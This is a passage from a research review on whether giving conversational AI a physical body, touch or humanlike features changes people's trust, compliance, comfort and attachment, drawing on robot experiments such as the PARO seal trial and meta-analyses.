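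Newer studies have not yet settled the matter. In the pilot test of *Botson*, six people solved a small crossword with help from GPT-4o, once through a little humanoid robot and once through the voice-only version of ChatGPT. They rated the robot 2.83 out of 5 for helpfulness and the voice alone 4.33. The robot had a harsher voice and people had to press a button to start talking, so its low score may have little to do with its body. In the peer-support experiment *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, which added a virtual human to a voice, people likewise rated the voice alone as more effective (8.15 against 7.2).

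Two papers use designs that hold more factors constant. In *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026), each participant talks through a personal problem with Pepper and with an Amazon Echo Dot speaker, and fills in a form with the same questions. The study takes place in one session of about an hour, so it can't show change over time. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) presents a tool that adds an animated figure to a commercial voice assistant without changing the assistant's words or audio. This isolates the effect of the figure almost perfectly, but the figure is on a screen. Using the same approach with a physical robot over several weeks would answer the question the USC study leaves open.

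The age of the models matters too. USC Viterbi's *Can AI Be Your Therapist?* (2025) describes a related analysis in which 26 students did CBT exercises by text with GPT-3.5. The model matched its users' language and tone less well than therapists did and, according to USC Viterbi, less well than untrained people offering support online. If a better model makes text feel like good company, a body may add less. But a current model might gain more from a body than GPT-3.5 did if the robot's gestures were well timed. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants felt that Pepper's random gestures didn't live up to its fluent speech, and one found the mismatch "kind of creepy".

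### Following the agent's instructions

These studies provide less evidence about deference. *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* (Konijn, Peeper and colleagues, 2026) found the largest effect, but it used scripted therapy instead of a language model. In its first experiment, 39 students had three short sessions within a week with a text website, a website with an avatar, or a NAO robot that kept still. The sessions included exercises to do at home, such as slow breathing whenever a distressing thought came up, and students then rated how fully they had done them on a scale from 1 to 6.

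For the breathing exercise, the averages were 5.08 with the robot, 3.08 with the avatar and 1.77 with text. The gap between robot and text is equivalent to a d of about 3.2, which is suspiciously large at four times the usual threshold for a large effect. The robot group had to travel to a room for every session, while the others could log in from anywhere, and people who travel for therapy may take its homework more seriously.

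Konijn and colleagues removed this difference in a second experiment. All 22 students came to the laboratory and used either the robot or a laptop showing a picture of it. The robot group still reported a stronger bond with their "therapist" and more satisfaction, and all of them completed every session, while two of the ten laptop users dropped out. But the robot group did not report following the advice significantly more often (p = 0.47). The sample was about half the planned size, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect, but the very large effect from the first experiment did not recur when everyone had to make the same trip. Neither experiment found that the robot improved loneliness or mood more than the screen did.

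In *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024) make a broader claim about influence than their data support. They gave 60 people a health coach that ran on GPT-4. Twenty chatted with it by text, and 40 wore a headset and spoke to a lifelike figure in a virtual living room. Both groups talked to it for about ten minutes in total. Social presence averaged 2.81 out of 5 in text and 3.16 in the headset, a medium effect (d ≈ 0.55). The feeling of sharing a place with the coach differed more, averaging 2.58 in text and 3.49 in the headset.

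Afterwards the researchers offered everyone a snack and noted whether they took something healthy, which is a good objective measure of whether people follow a health coach. However, Lim and colleagues analysed this measure only among the headset users, to test whether having a coach of the same gender mattered, and found no significant effect. They nevertheless describe embodiment as "a crucial factor" in AI's influence on behaviour. Their experiment shows that a speaking figure in a headset feels more present than text, but not that people are more likely to do what the figure recommends. It also can't separate the effect of the figure from that of the voice or the headset.

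In Kim and colleagues' haggling task, the agent tried to sell at the highest price it could. Several participants thought the robot was more reliable than the text agent, and three were less willing to negotiate over expensive items by text. One would discuss a coffee machine that way but not a car. It would be concerning if a body made people more willing to do business with a seller whose interests oppose their own. The study did not measure the prices people agreed to pay, so it cannot show whether the robot had more influence over how much they spent.

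In the USC interviews, robot users complained much less than chatbot users about the model's faults, although both groups got generic advice and conversations that ended too soon. If people forgive a robot's mistakes more easily, they may also keep trusting it longer than they should. But students who liked Blossom did not necessarily treat it as an authority, and one thought a robot "that cute" carried less authority than a licensed therapist.

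None of these experiments tested whether people would follow deliberately wrong advice. Kim and colleagues recorded some accidental errors, including one in which Pepper suggested that a participant could ski on a baking tray. The participant doubted that this would work and felt less connected to the robot afterwards. Most people would spot such a mistake in any medium, so this case can't show whether a body makes plausible errors more persuasive.

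## A robot in the room compared with a robot on a screen

The Blossom study could not isolate the effect of having the robot in the room. Comparing a robot in the room with the same robot on video isolates it better, because the face, voice, gestures and script stay the same. If people react differently to the two, being in the same room as the robot is the likely reason. Researchers have made this comparison since at least 2004, partly to find out whether cheap online studies can replace laboratory ones.

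### Putting books in the bin

Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) had people do simple tasks, such as moving books, with a humanoid robot that was either in front of them or on a live video feed. *A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI* (Liang and Nejat, 2022) appears to describe the same experiment, with 22 people in each group and an upper-body robot called Nico in a room that resembled a home. ("HRI" is human-robot interaction.) The tasks tested whether people greeted the robot, how much personal space they gave it, whether they cooperated with ordinary requests, and whether they would follow an odd request to throw books into a bin.

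People readily greeted the robot and helped it with ordinary jobs whether it was in the room or on a screen. But when it was in the room, they were more likely to throw the books away, kept a greater distance from it, and reported a more positive experience in questionnaires.

Pointing is harder to interpret on a flat screen, so people watching on video might have seen the robot gesture at a bin and assumed they had misunderstood. Bainbridge and colleagues checked this by adding three-dimensional information to the video to make the gestures clear, but the difference between the in-person and video conditions remained.

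With groups this small, only a large difference would stand out from chance. If about half of all participants complied, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be

√(0.25/22 + 0.25/22) ≈ 0.15

and compliance would have to differ by about 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. A small experiment that does find a significant difference often overestimates it, so the true effect may be smaller.

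Bainbridge and colleagues treated the bin request as a test of trust. It is better evidence of deference than of overtrust, because the book could be retrieved and participants could reasonably assume that somebody in the laboratory had a reason for the request. The extra distance is harder to interpret, because only the robot in the room could hit someone with its arm.

### Counting the results

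The first reviews of such experiments mostly supported the findings of Bainbridge and colleagues. Across 33 experiments, Li found that robots in the room were more persuasive than robots or virtual characters on a screen, and people viewed them more positively. People also performed tasks better with a robot in the room than with one on video. They responded no differently to a real robot shown on a screen than to an animated character, so Li attributed the advantage to the robot's presence in the room.

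Deng and colleagues compared physical robots with virtual or bodiless agents. By their percentages, the physical robot did better in 41 of 65 experiments, mostly better in another 10, equally well in 10, and worse or mostly worse in 4. People rated the robot more favourably in 43 of the 57 experiments that measured their opinions of the agent, and rated the alternative more favourably in 7. Task performance was better with the robot in 37 experiments and with the alternative in 3, and 12 showed no clear difference.

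These numbers would be hard to get by luck. If presence made no difference and each of the 50 experiments with a clear result on opinions were a coin toss, 43 or more would favour the robot in the room about once in ten million tries. But researchers may be more likely to publish such results, which would tilt the count.

A count also cannot measure how large the advantage is. A tally of 43 to 7 could come from a large benefit or from a small but fairly consistent one.

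### Averaging the results

*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) averaged effect sizes from studies that compared a robot in the room with a similar robot on a screen or in virtual reality. It examined anthropomorphism, social presence and engagement, and found no significant difference in any of them.

| Outcome | Studies averaged | People | Mean r | 95% confidence interval |
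|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | 642 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 |
| Social presence | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 |

The tables list these results under "non-physical", so a minus sign probably means that the image scored lower than the robot in the room. Esterwood and colleagues conclude that images are "viable alternatives" to real robots, and that physical presence may matter less than researchers had thought.

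The confidence intervals don't support such a strong conclusion. The interval for social presence extends down to an r of −0.41, or a d of about −0.9, which is a large effect. The data are therefore compatible with a large advantage for the robot in the room, no difference, or a modest advantage for the image. Only the interval for anthropomorphism is narrow enough to rule out a medium-sized average effect in either direction.

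Virtual reality also complicates the average because, unlike a phone, it can place a life-sized robot a metre from the user. When Esterwood and colleagues separated virtual reality from ordinary screens, the average for social presence was −0.25 for screens (interval −0.57 to 0.04) and almost exactly zero for virtual reality. The screen result is equivalent to a d of about −0.5 and just misses significance. Only four studies used virtual reality, so the difference between the two could be due to chance. For someone choosing between a robot and an app, however, the ordinary screen is the more relevant comparison.

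*Physically Present or Virtually Represented* (2025), a larger analysis of 30 studies with 1,944 participants, gives firmer evidence that a robot's physical presence has only a small effect on how accepting people are of it. Acceptance includes attitudes, trust, enjoyment, anxiety, and intended and actual use. The average effect was 0.07, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16.

The abstract labels this number r², but neither a squared correlation nor the lower end of its interval can be negative. Esterwood and colleagues use a similar symbol in their text for numbers that their tables label as mean r. The 0.07 is therefore almost certainly a plain correlation, equivalent to a d of 0.14. An r² of 0.07 would mean an r of about 0.26, nearly four times as large.

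A d of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring condition would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other condition about 54% of the time. The far end of the interval corresponds to a d of about 0.32, so presence may have a small average effect on acceptance, but a large one is unlikely.

### Why the reviews disagree

Liang and Nejat also averaged effect sizes, and they found a clear advantage for robots in the room. They used 14 studies of robots that helped people with health, daily life or mental exercises. The overall effect, using a version of d corrected for small samples, was 0.76, with an interval from 0.37 to 1.15. At that size, a random person with the robot in the room would score higher than a random person with the video about 70% of the time. The choice between counting and averaging therefore doesn't fully explain why the reviews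 disagree.

Part of the disagreement is about which studies to include. Esterwood and colleagues combined the experiments in the two earlier reviews with those from their own search and identified 77 relevant publications. Only 12 gave enough data to calculate an effect on anthropomorphism, 12 on social presence and 10 on engagement, which together make up the 34 studies in the paper's headline figure. The researchers then excluded five results as outliers, three of them on social presence, although including them did not significantly change the conclusions. Each average is based on so few studies that a few different choices about which to include could change it substantially.

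The reviews also covered different outcomes. Esterwood and colleagues sorted outcomes into 16 groups and analysed three, none of which was persuasion or compliance. Their results therefore do not contradict Li's on persuasion, because a robot could seem no more humanlike in person than on video and still be harder to refuse.

Publication bias probably explains some of the gap too. In the studies that Liang and Nejat averaged, smaller experiments tended to report bigger effects (p = 0.002), as you would expect if small studies with disappointing results stayed unpublished. Esterwood and colleagues found no such pattern with the same kind of test, but they had only nine to eleven studies for each outcome, so the test could easily have missed one.

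The biggest difficulty is that the experiments disagree with each other far more than chance would allow. Meta-analysts measure this with I², the share of the variation between results that sampling error cannot explain:

I² = (Q − df) / Q

Here Q measures how widely the results are spread relative to their expected random error, and df is the number of studies minus one. For anthropomorphism, Q was 28.11 with 11 studies, so I² is (28.11 − 10) / 28.11, or 64%. I² was 79% for social presence and 75% for engagement. In the analysis by Liang and Nejat, it reached 97%.

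In the tables of Esterwood and colleagues, the effects on social presence average −0.12 and have a variance of 0.12, so their standard deviation is about 0.35, nearly three times the size of the average. Some experiments must have found a strong advantage for the real robot and others an advantage for its image.

Nobody has yet explained the variation. Neither the type of display (screen or virtual reality) nor the robot's human shape accounted for it. Liang and Nejat found an average effect of 0.76 for humanoids and 0.80 for other robots, although the second figure comes from only three studies. Deng and colleagues suspect that the robot's social role matters. In their review, the experiments in which physical robots did worse were clustered, and three of them involved robots acting as peers in creative tasks. The idea is reasonable, but they formed it after seeing the results, so it needs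 a test on new data.

### What people say and what they do

Another possible explanation is that presence changes behaviour more than opinions. According to Esterwood and colleagues, a 2023 meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues found that a physical body improved objective outcomes but not subjective ones. If this is right, studies that rely on questionnaires will miss much of the effect of presence. Both 2025 analyses rely heavily on questionnaires, and the one on anthropomorphism used only subjective measures.

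Roesler and colleagues were studying the benefits of humanlike design, so they did not directly compare the same robot in a room and on a screen. Still, an experiment by Segura and colleagues, which Deng and colleagues discuss, shows the same split. People chose a robot companion more often than a virtual version of it and found the robot less annoying, but their ratings did not reflect this preference.

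Esterwood and colleagues say their results contradict those of Roesler and colleagues, because presence had no significant effect on engagement even when researchers measured it objectively, for example by how long people interacted. The average effect on objective engagement, from five studies, had an interval from −0.61 to 0.26. That interval is wide enough to be compatible with a large effect, so the result is only weak evidence against Roesler and colleagues. In the acceptance analysis, the type of measure did not explain the variation.

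Deng and colleagues interpreted their counts the opposite way. Measures of task performance produced almost twice as many neutral results as measures of opinion, so they suggested that a body affects what people think of a robot more than how well they do their task. But performance is different from deference, because someone who follows every suggestion a robot makes can do worse if the suggestions are bad.

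Liang and Nejat found an average effect of 0.65 on perceptions and attitudes and 0.80 on what they call efficacy, but these averages don't settle the matter either. The intervals overlap heavily, and efficacy combines task performance, compliance, mental workload and even social presence, which is a feeling. Some of the performance gains may also be unrelated to social influence. In one of the studies, 31 children with hearing impairments recognised a robot's sign language more accurately in person than on a screen, perhaps only because hands are easier to read in three dimensions.

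### Following requests and advice

The experiments that recorded whether people complied with the robot give more direct evidence about deference. Liang and Nejat describe four, including one that matches the work of Bainbridge and colleagues.

| Robot and task | What the robot wanted | More compliance in person? |
|---|---|---|
| Nico, moving books | Throw books into a bin | Yes |
| NAO, matching shapes | Reconsider an answer | Yes |
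| RoboThespian, in a shopping mall | Follow spoken instructions and agree to a photo | No |
| NAO and Roomba, finding targets in radar images | Accept ambiguous feedback | No significant difference |

The shape-matching experiment is the closest to asking a chatbot for advice. Sixty students answered ten questions aloud, heard the robot's opinion of each answer, and then decided whether to change it. The robot influenced their decisions more when it was in the room, and they rated it as more credible. But changing an answer is evidence of overtrust only if the robot's advice was bad. In the radar task, the coach's ambiguous feedback gave people reason to doubt it, and its presence in the room made no measurable difference to how much they complied.

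The mall study was by far the largest, with 7,685 participants. Passers-by responded more to the robot in person than to its image on a large screen, and were more committed to the interaction, but they were no more compliant. A commercial robot that gets more people to stop and talk can still influence more of them in total, even if each person is no more likely to comply.

Kiesler and colleagues found that people who heard health advice from a robot in the room were more likely to choose a healthy snack afterwards than people who heard it from the robot on video or from an on-screen character. Lim and colleagues did not make this comparison with their virtual coach. Powers and colleagues found that people remembered less of a conversation with a real robot than with a virtual one, possibly because the novelty of the real robot distracted them. A robot's physical presence may therefore make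 its advice more persuasive at the time but leave people remembering less of it later.

*The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* reports an experiment that divided 100 people into five groups. One group solved puzzles without advice, and another got random advice from the robot. The other three got advice tailored to them, from the robot in the room, a video of the robot, or its voice alone, which is closer to a voice assistant. Liang and Nejat describe what appears to be the same 100-person study, done with a small, chick-like robot called Keepon. They report that people did better with the robot beside their laptop than with its image on the screen, and that people found the image more distracting. The tailored advice was meant to help, so following it more closely was probably sensible. No group heard random advice from a voice or a video, so the experiment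 can't show whether presence makes people follow bad advice.

A companion robot's role could also weaken its influence. Deng and colleagues found that in physical tasks, robots acting as superiors or subordinates had a clear advantage over screen versions, but robots acting as equals, such as one that led older adults in chair exercises, did not. They speculate that people have less confidence in an equal than in an expert, and feel less duty toward an equal than toward a helper in need. If so, a robot sold as a friend might have less authority than the same robot sold as a coach, although people have obeyed robots in emergencies, which shows how much the setting matters too.

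### The missing comparison with a text chatbot

The choice for someone considering a humanoid is rarely between a robot and a live video of it. It is usually between a robot and an app that has no face, and often no voice. For any outcome, the difference between the two has two parts:

(robot in room − text chatbot) = (robot in room − robot on screen) + (robot on screen − text chatbot)

The experiments here measure only the first part on the right. The second could be positive or negative. In the peer-support experiment, for example, adding a virtual human to a voice slightly lowered trust. A robot could therefore do much better than its own image on a screen and still do no better than a chatbot. Esterwood and colleagues leave the comparison with chatbots to future work.

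The participants were also younger than many likely owners. Their average age in the 2025 analysis was about 30, and Liang and Nejat call for more comparisons with older adults. Liang and Nejat's review and the two before it were published before ChatGPT was released, so the robots they covered could not converse as freely as one running a current language model.

Presence can also make a robot less appealing. Paetzel and colleagues found that the same robot seemed eerier in the room than on video. Many robots in these studies were small or plainly mechanical, so the results may not apply to a humanoid whose face and movements look almost human.

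The evidence is thinnest on attachment. Most of the experiments that Deng and colleagues reviewed involved short interactions. In the shape-matching study, people reported more attachment to the robot in the room, but they had interacted with it for only ten questions. Under the definitions used by Khan and Blagrove, this is at most a favourable first impression.

Liang and Nejat nevertheless suggest that a remote robot may be suitable as a companion, because they detected no difference in how positive people's experience was. Their average across five studies favoured the robot in the room by 1.95 standard deviations, with an interval from −1.41 to 5.31. This estimate is too imprecise to support any recommendation about companions.

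Deng and colleagues expect bodies to matter most for relationships. They think an agent without a body is good enough for running an information kiosk or for hearing personal disclosures, but they recommend a physical robot as a home companion because it should build more rapport. However, the USC students confided more in Blossom than in the chatbot, which complicates the advice about personal disclosures.

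These effects could grow or fade over time. Deng and colleagues argue that a robot's appearance shapes people's initial expectations, which they then adjust as they see what it can do. If so, trust that comes from a robot's body should fade once the owner has seen it make enough mistakes. Attachment may not fade in the same way, because an owner who knows that a robot is clumsy and often wrong can still miss it when it is gone.

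## Touch: the robot seal trial and experiments with robots that touch people

People can hold, stroke or hug a robot in the room, and some robots can pat or hug them back, but chatbots can't touch or be touched. Researchers can make a chatbot's words warmer or colder, as Kirk and colleagues did, but studies of text can't show what happens when a machine that says something kind also takes the user's hand, so evidence about touch has to come from robots. One of the largest trials used a robot that can't talk.

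### A robot seal with and without its motors

PARO, the furry robot seal, weighs about as much as a newborn baby. It moves its tail and flippers, opens and closes its eyes, makes seal noises and responds to stroking. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of PARO with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. The researchers randomly assigned whole homes instead of individuals so that residents in one group would not come across another group's seals. Nine homes used the working robot, ten used the same seal with its robotic functions disabled, and nine continued their usual care.

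A research assistant gave each resident the seal three afternoons a week for ten weeks. Each time, the assistant recited a short introduction and left for 15 minutes. In earlier PARO studies, someone had stayed to encourage the interaction, so it was hard to tell whether people were responding to the robot or to that person. Assistants filmed the residents at several points, and coders measured how long the residents looked at the seal, talked, or showed pleasure or agitation.

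Because the two seals looked the same, the working robot's effect divides into two parts:

(working seal − usual care) = (switched-off seal − usual care) + (working seal − switched-off seal)

The first part on the right is the effect of having something soft to hold, and the second is the effect of the robot's movements, sounds and responses. The table gives the average differences over the ten weeks, with statistically significant ones in bold.

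| Filmed behaviour | Working seal against usual care | Switched-off seal against usual care | Working seal against switched-off seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | **+1.12** | +0.32 | +0.79 |
| Neutral expression | **−3.09** | **−3.58** | +0.50 |
| Reduction in agitation | **+3.33** | +2.05 | +1.28 |
| Looking at the seal | No seal | No seal | **+13.06** |
| Talking | No seal | No seal | **+3.61** |

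The switched-off seal accounted for about 60% of the reduction in agitation and all of the reduction in neutral expressions, but less than a third of the extra pleasure. These shares are rough because several of the underlying differences were not statistically significant. The effects on mood and agitation were small, with a d of 0.2 or less. The three groups did not differ when care staff rated agitation by questionnaire, although many staff left the form incomplete.

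Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be good enough when money is short. That is reasonable advice, but the trial did not show that the working seal and the toy were equally good for mood. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in pleasure is −0.15 to 1.74, equivalent to a d between about 0 and 0.3, so the working seal may have given no more pleasure than the toy, or somewhat more.

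The seal's responsiveness had a clearer effect on attention. Residents given a working seal looked at it much more than those given a switched-off one (d = 0.61) and talked somewhat more (d = 0.29). Both groups looked at their seals less as the weeks passed, but the gap between them barely narrowed, from 13.8 points in week 1 to 12.3 in week 10. The gap in pleasure fell from 5.5 points to 1.2 over the same period.

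The trial doesn't fully separate the effects of softness and response. No assistant visited residents in usual care to bring them something, so part of the toy's effect may have come from the visit. The trial also had no seal that moved at random, so it can't show whether the robot's effect came from responding or just from moving. Each video coder worked on only one group, so differences between coders could have looked like differences between seals, though agreement between coders was very high.

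The researchers did not measure attachment, but they did find that anger rose in the PARO group in weeks 1 and 5. The videos showed that a few residents became angry when the assistant removed the seal, while others were angry because it had interrupted them or because other residents kept handling it. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the PARO group was not significantly sadder than the usual-care group, and none of the benefits remained. This is weak evidence against a lasting bond, because many of the residents were severely impaired and may not have remembered the seal.

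### Pain, heart rate and hormones

Khan and Blagrove predicted that only a robot capable of responsive contact would calm the body in ways that text and screens can't. Geva, Hermoni and Levy-Tzedek (2022), in *Interaction Matters*, came close to testing this with 60 healthy young adults. Participants rated the pain of a heated probe on one forearm, first without PARO and then while resting their other hand on PARO. The robot was switched on for half of the participants and off for the rest, who weren't told it was a robot.

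Mild pain fell by 1.3 points out of 10 with the working robot and by 0.2 with the switched-off one, a difference equivalent to a d of about 0.65. Strong pain fell equally in both groups. The robot's responses therefore helped with mild pain, as the prediction implies. For strong pain, either a furry object was enough or the ratings would have fallen anyway. The paper's full title also claims a stronger effect on stress. Stress fell significantly in only one group, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.2).

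*Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* (Geva, Uzefovsky and Levy-Tzedek, 2020) reports an earlier experiment with 83 people, which measured pain while participants touched the active robot and while it was merely nearby. Strong pain fell by 2.0 points with touch and by 1.0 with the robot nearby. In a control group that never met PARO, it was 1.4 points below the starting level at the second measurement and 0.9 below at the third. Having the robot nearby therefore did no better than having no robot, and only touching it seemed to help.

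The same experiment did not support the popular idea that cuddling a robot releases oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Salivary oxytocin fell from 29.0 to 23.1 picograms per millilitre in the PARO group and hardly changed in the control group. Geva and colleagues suggest that levels were high at first because the laboratory was stressful, and that PARO helped people relax. But oxytocin had already fallen by the third of four samples, when half of the PARO group had only read an article and not yet met the robot. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, a review by Howcroft, Giannaccini and colleagues (2026), mentions research in which long-term owners of LOVOT had higher oxytocin than other people. Those owners chose to buy and keep a cuddly robot, so they may have differed from other people before they owned one.

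Other physiological results are also mixed. The table draws mainly on *Calming Effects of Touch in Human, Animal, and Robotic Interaction*, a review that includes the Haptic Creature (a furry machine that imitates breathing) and Hugvie (a roughly person-shaped cushion that holds a phone).

| Contact | People | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching PARO in a care home, against no robot | 21 | Blood pressure and heart rate fell | Diastolic pressure rose again within five minutes |
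| Stroking the Haptic Creature, breathing against still | 38 | Heart rate, breathing rate and anxiety were lower | No separate test against sitting alone |
| NAO touching the shoulder during a frightening film | 39 | Nothing | Heart rate, cortisol, skin conductance, mood |
| The same robot and a similar set-up, two years later | 67 | Heart rate fell | Skin conductance, breathing, mood |
| Hugging Hugvie during a phone call | 18 | Cortisol, a stress hormone, was lower | Calmness and mood |
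| Hugvie again, in a similar experiment | 29 | Anxiety was lower | Cortisol and reported stress |

Neither pair of similar experiments produced consistent results. In the NAO experiments, Willemse and van Erp suspect that the touch worked the second time because participants had met the robot before the film, but they did not test this against a group that hadn't. In the Hugvie experiments, the first found an effect on a hormone, while the second found one on a questionnaire instead. The experiments used many measures and small groups, so some of these results could be due to chance. The choice of comparison activity also matters, because in several of the studies in *Calming Effects of Touch in Human, Animal, and Robotic Interaction*, reading quietly calmed people about as much as petting a dog.

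*A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis of the physical and mental health* (Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of the average effect by combining 85 studies of adults and children that compared touch with no touch. Effects are in g, which can be read like d. For physical health, touch from objects and robots had an effect of 0.56, and touch from people 0.51. For mental health, the effect was 0.34 for objects and robots and 0.58 for people, a significant difference. Only about 14 of the studies used objects or robots, and the analysis pooled the two, so it can't show whether a robot is better than a cushion. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests the averages are somewhat too high.

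### When the robot does the touching

*A wearable soft robot that can alleviate the pain and fear* points out that in the PARO experiments people touched the robot, but it did not reach out to touch them. Touch that the robot starts is more relevant to deference. Psychologists have long known that people are more likely to agree to a request from someone who briefly touches them. They call this the Midas touch, after an experiment in which waitresses who touched customers received bigger tips.

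Hoffmann and Krämer (2021), in *The persuasive power of robot touch*, tested whether a robot's touch can persuade people. Forty-eight students talked to NAO, a 57-centimetre-tall plastic robot acting as a student counsellor. Each student rested a hand on a box, supposedly so that a wristband could measure stress. At four points in the conversation, the robot leaned forward and either patted the student's hand three times or, for half the students, made the same movement slightly higher without touching anything. During the third gesture, it mentioned a popular business English course and asked whether the student was interested.

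Of those who gave a clear answer, 17 of 21 (81%) said yes after a pat, compared with 10 of 21 (48%) without one. The paper reports 63% and 37%, but those figures are each group's share of all the yes answers. The published test gives p = 0.02, while Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives about 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 6 to 60 percentage points, so the effect could be anywhere from very small to very large.

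The pats did not make people like the robot more. Students rated its warmth and likeability at 2.90 out of 5 with touch and 2.94 without, and their closeness to it at 1.92 and 2.00 out of 7. They smiled and laughed more with touch, and felt better during the conversation. If the result on compliance is real, touch made people more deferential without making them fonder of the robot, and researchers would not have detected this effect with a questionnaire about the relationship.

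The experiment is weak evidence about overtrust, because the advice was harmless and agreeing that a course sounds interesting takes no effort. Shiomi and colleagues measured effort instead. Their small robot asked people to keep doing a dull task on a computer, and those whose hands it stroked continued for longer. People who only touched the robot's motionless hand did not show the same increase, which is some evidence that being touched matters more than touching. However, participants had to put a hand on the robot before it could stroke them, so they had already gone along with one request.

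Touch did not always increase compliance. Willemse and colleagues found that the hand on the shoulder during the frightening films did not make people more willing to donate money. In another experiment that Hoffmann and Krämer review, a robot touched people's arms while they received unfair offers in a bargaining game. The participants' brain activity suggested that the offers felt less unfair, but their behaviour did not change. Kolesnyk, Sallaberry and colleagues report in *Touch by an untrustworthy agent in a negotiation setting reduces compliance* that touch can reduce compliance when people have reason to distrust the agent. A sales robot that touches customers might therefore sell less if they know it is working for the seller.

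Touch may also change how people take criticism. Howcroft and colleagues describe an experiment in which 332 people watched video of a large robot criticising somebody who was working at a computer. Viewers thought the robot's words were fairer when it also patted the person's back. People who are actually patted by a robot may react differently from those who only watch.

It isn't clear whether it helps for a robot to warn people before touching them. In one study, people in a hospital bed were more agitated and less accepting when a robot announced that it was about to rub their arm. In a later study with the humanoid Pepper, people felt safer and liked the robot more when it announced the contact. Consent could justify requiring companion robots to ask first, whether or not asking makes the touch more pleasant. Hoffmann and Krämer excluded one woman who strongly disliked touch because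 her answers were so unlike the others'. Their averages therefore describe people who don't mind a robot touching them, but some people who use a home robot will mind.

### Hugs and held hands

Studies of hugging robots have mostly tested whether people will tolerate them. HuggieBot, a robot with a soft, warm, inflatable torso, asks "Can I have a hug, please?" and then senses whether the person is holding, rubbing, patting or squeezing it. In studies with 32 and 16 people, participants preferred quick responses and gentle squeezes. They found the robot mechanical when it copied every gesture exactly and more natural when it varied its responses. After several hugs, they also felt that it understood them better. The studies had no comparison group that met HuggieBot without hugging it, so familiarity alone could explain that change.

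Nie and colleagues had people watch a horror film beside a small humanoid robot, and some held its hand. A warm hand increased trust compared with a cold one or none. People who held the warm hand also reported more friendship, and more fear of the robot, than people who held no hand. Warmth may make a robot hand seem uncannily human as well as more comforting.

The most direct evidence on attachment comes from an experiment with 30 students in China, summarised by Howcroft and colleagues. Pepper talked to the students about stress from work and study for 10 to 15 minutes, and placed its hand on some participants' hands. Touch raised their attachment scores with both a humanlike and a mechanical voice, but made them more willing to confide only with the humanlike voice. Feeling that the robot was empathetic accounted for about two fifths of the effect on attachment. Because the conversations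 were so short, these scores probably measure a warm first impression. Hoffmann and Krämer found no such effect on closeness, perhaps because NAO patted participants during a conversation about courses rather than about their stress.

These effects don't require a humanlike body. Two Japanese teams used industrial robot arms to stroke people gently while a recorded or synthetic voice said things such as "How are you feeling?" The words made the stroking feel more pleasant and more human in one study, with 31 participants, and helped people tolerate stronger electric shocks in the other, with 37. Hugvie is a cushion with no motors. A company could add touch to a chatbot without building a robot by putting a phone inside such a cushion, although the cushion couldn't hug the user back.

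### Comfort and attachment

Most of these benefits look like comfort that lasts about as long as the contact, and comfort doesn't require a bond. Packheiser and colleagues found that adults benefited about as much from touch by a health professional as from touch by a partner, relative or friend (effect sizes of 0.50 and 0.51). People in the robot experiments could also have been soothed without caring much which robot touched them. Distress at losing a particular machine would be better evidence of attachment, but apart from noting those few angry moments in the PARO trial, researchers hardly looked for it in the touch experiments.

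Comfort might still grow into attachment if an owner relied on it every evening. A randomised hospital trial of Huggable, a robot teddy bear, hints that the appeal can be strong. Children aged 3 to 10 stayed engaged for longer and seemed happier with the robot than with a plush bear or a character on a tablet, and their parents thought they were in less pain. A hidden operator spoke for the robot and watched the child through its camera, so the children had a person's full attention. The trial doesn't show what a robot could achieve on its own, or whether the children missed it afterwards.

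A language model could now supply the conversation, but there is little evidence about robots that combine conversation with touch. In a search up to July 2025, Howcroft and colleagues found 11 robots that pair speech with emotional touch. Only one, EmoPus, used a language model. It is a soft octopus that sits on a desk and curls its tentacles around the user's hand, and its developers had not tested it on users. The experiments that compared speech with and without touch were short, and most used hard robots that weren't designed to comfort people. Willemse and colleagues blamed their first null result partly on NAO's plastic hand, which was at room temperature. Humanoids with warm artificial skin might do better, or they might provoke more of the fear that Nie and colleagues found with a warm hand.

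## Faces and human shape: does looking human add to having a body?

Robots shaped like a seal, a teddy bear and a cushion comforted people through touch, so a companion can be soothing without looking human. A human shape might still add something, but it combines several features, including limbs, a face, eyes that can meet the user's, and familiar gestures. To find out which of these matter, researchers have to change one at a time and keep the rest of the machine the same.

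### Which human features make a difference

Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, averaged the results of experiments that compared a more humanlike version of some feature with a more machinelike one. Their two meta-analyses covered social presence, with 2,498 people, and trust, with 4,147. Some of the "robots" were chatbots or on-screen characters.

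| Feature | Typical comparison | Social presence: mean r (results) | Trust: mean r (results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | More or less humanlike | 0.17 to 0.18 (25) | 0.14 to 0.17 (44) |
| Appearance | Humanlike or machinelike shape | 0.07 to 0.08 (4) | 0.10 to 0.12 (13) |
| Voice | Human or synthetic | 0.16 (7) | 0.13 (8) |
| Language | With or without humanlike phrasing | 0.12 (5) | 0.22 (7) |
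| Movement | Smooth or jerky, gesturing or not | 0.24 to 0.30 (4) | 0.20 to 0.31 (8) |
| Face | With or without gaze or expressions | 0.69 (1) | 0.17 to 0.28 (6) |

Some papers reported only that a result was not significant. Xu and colleagues ran their analysis once counting those results as zero and once leaving them out, which produces the ranges.

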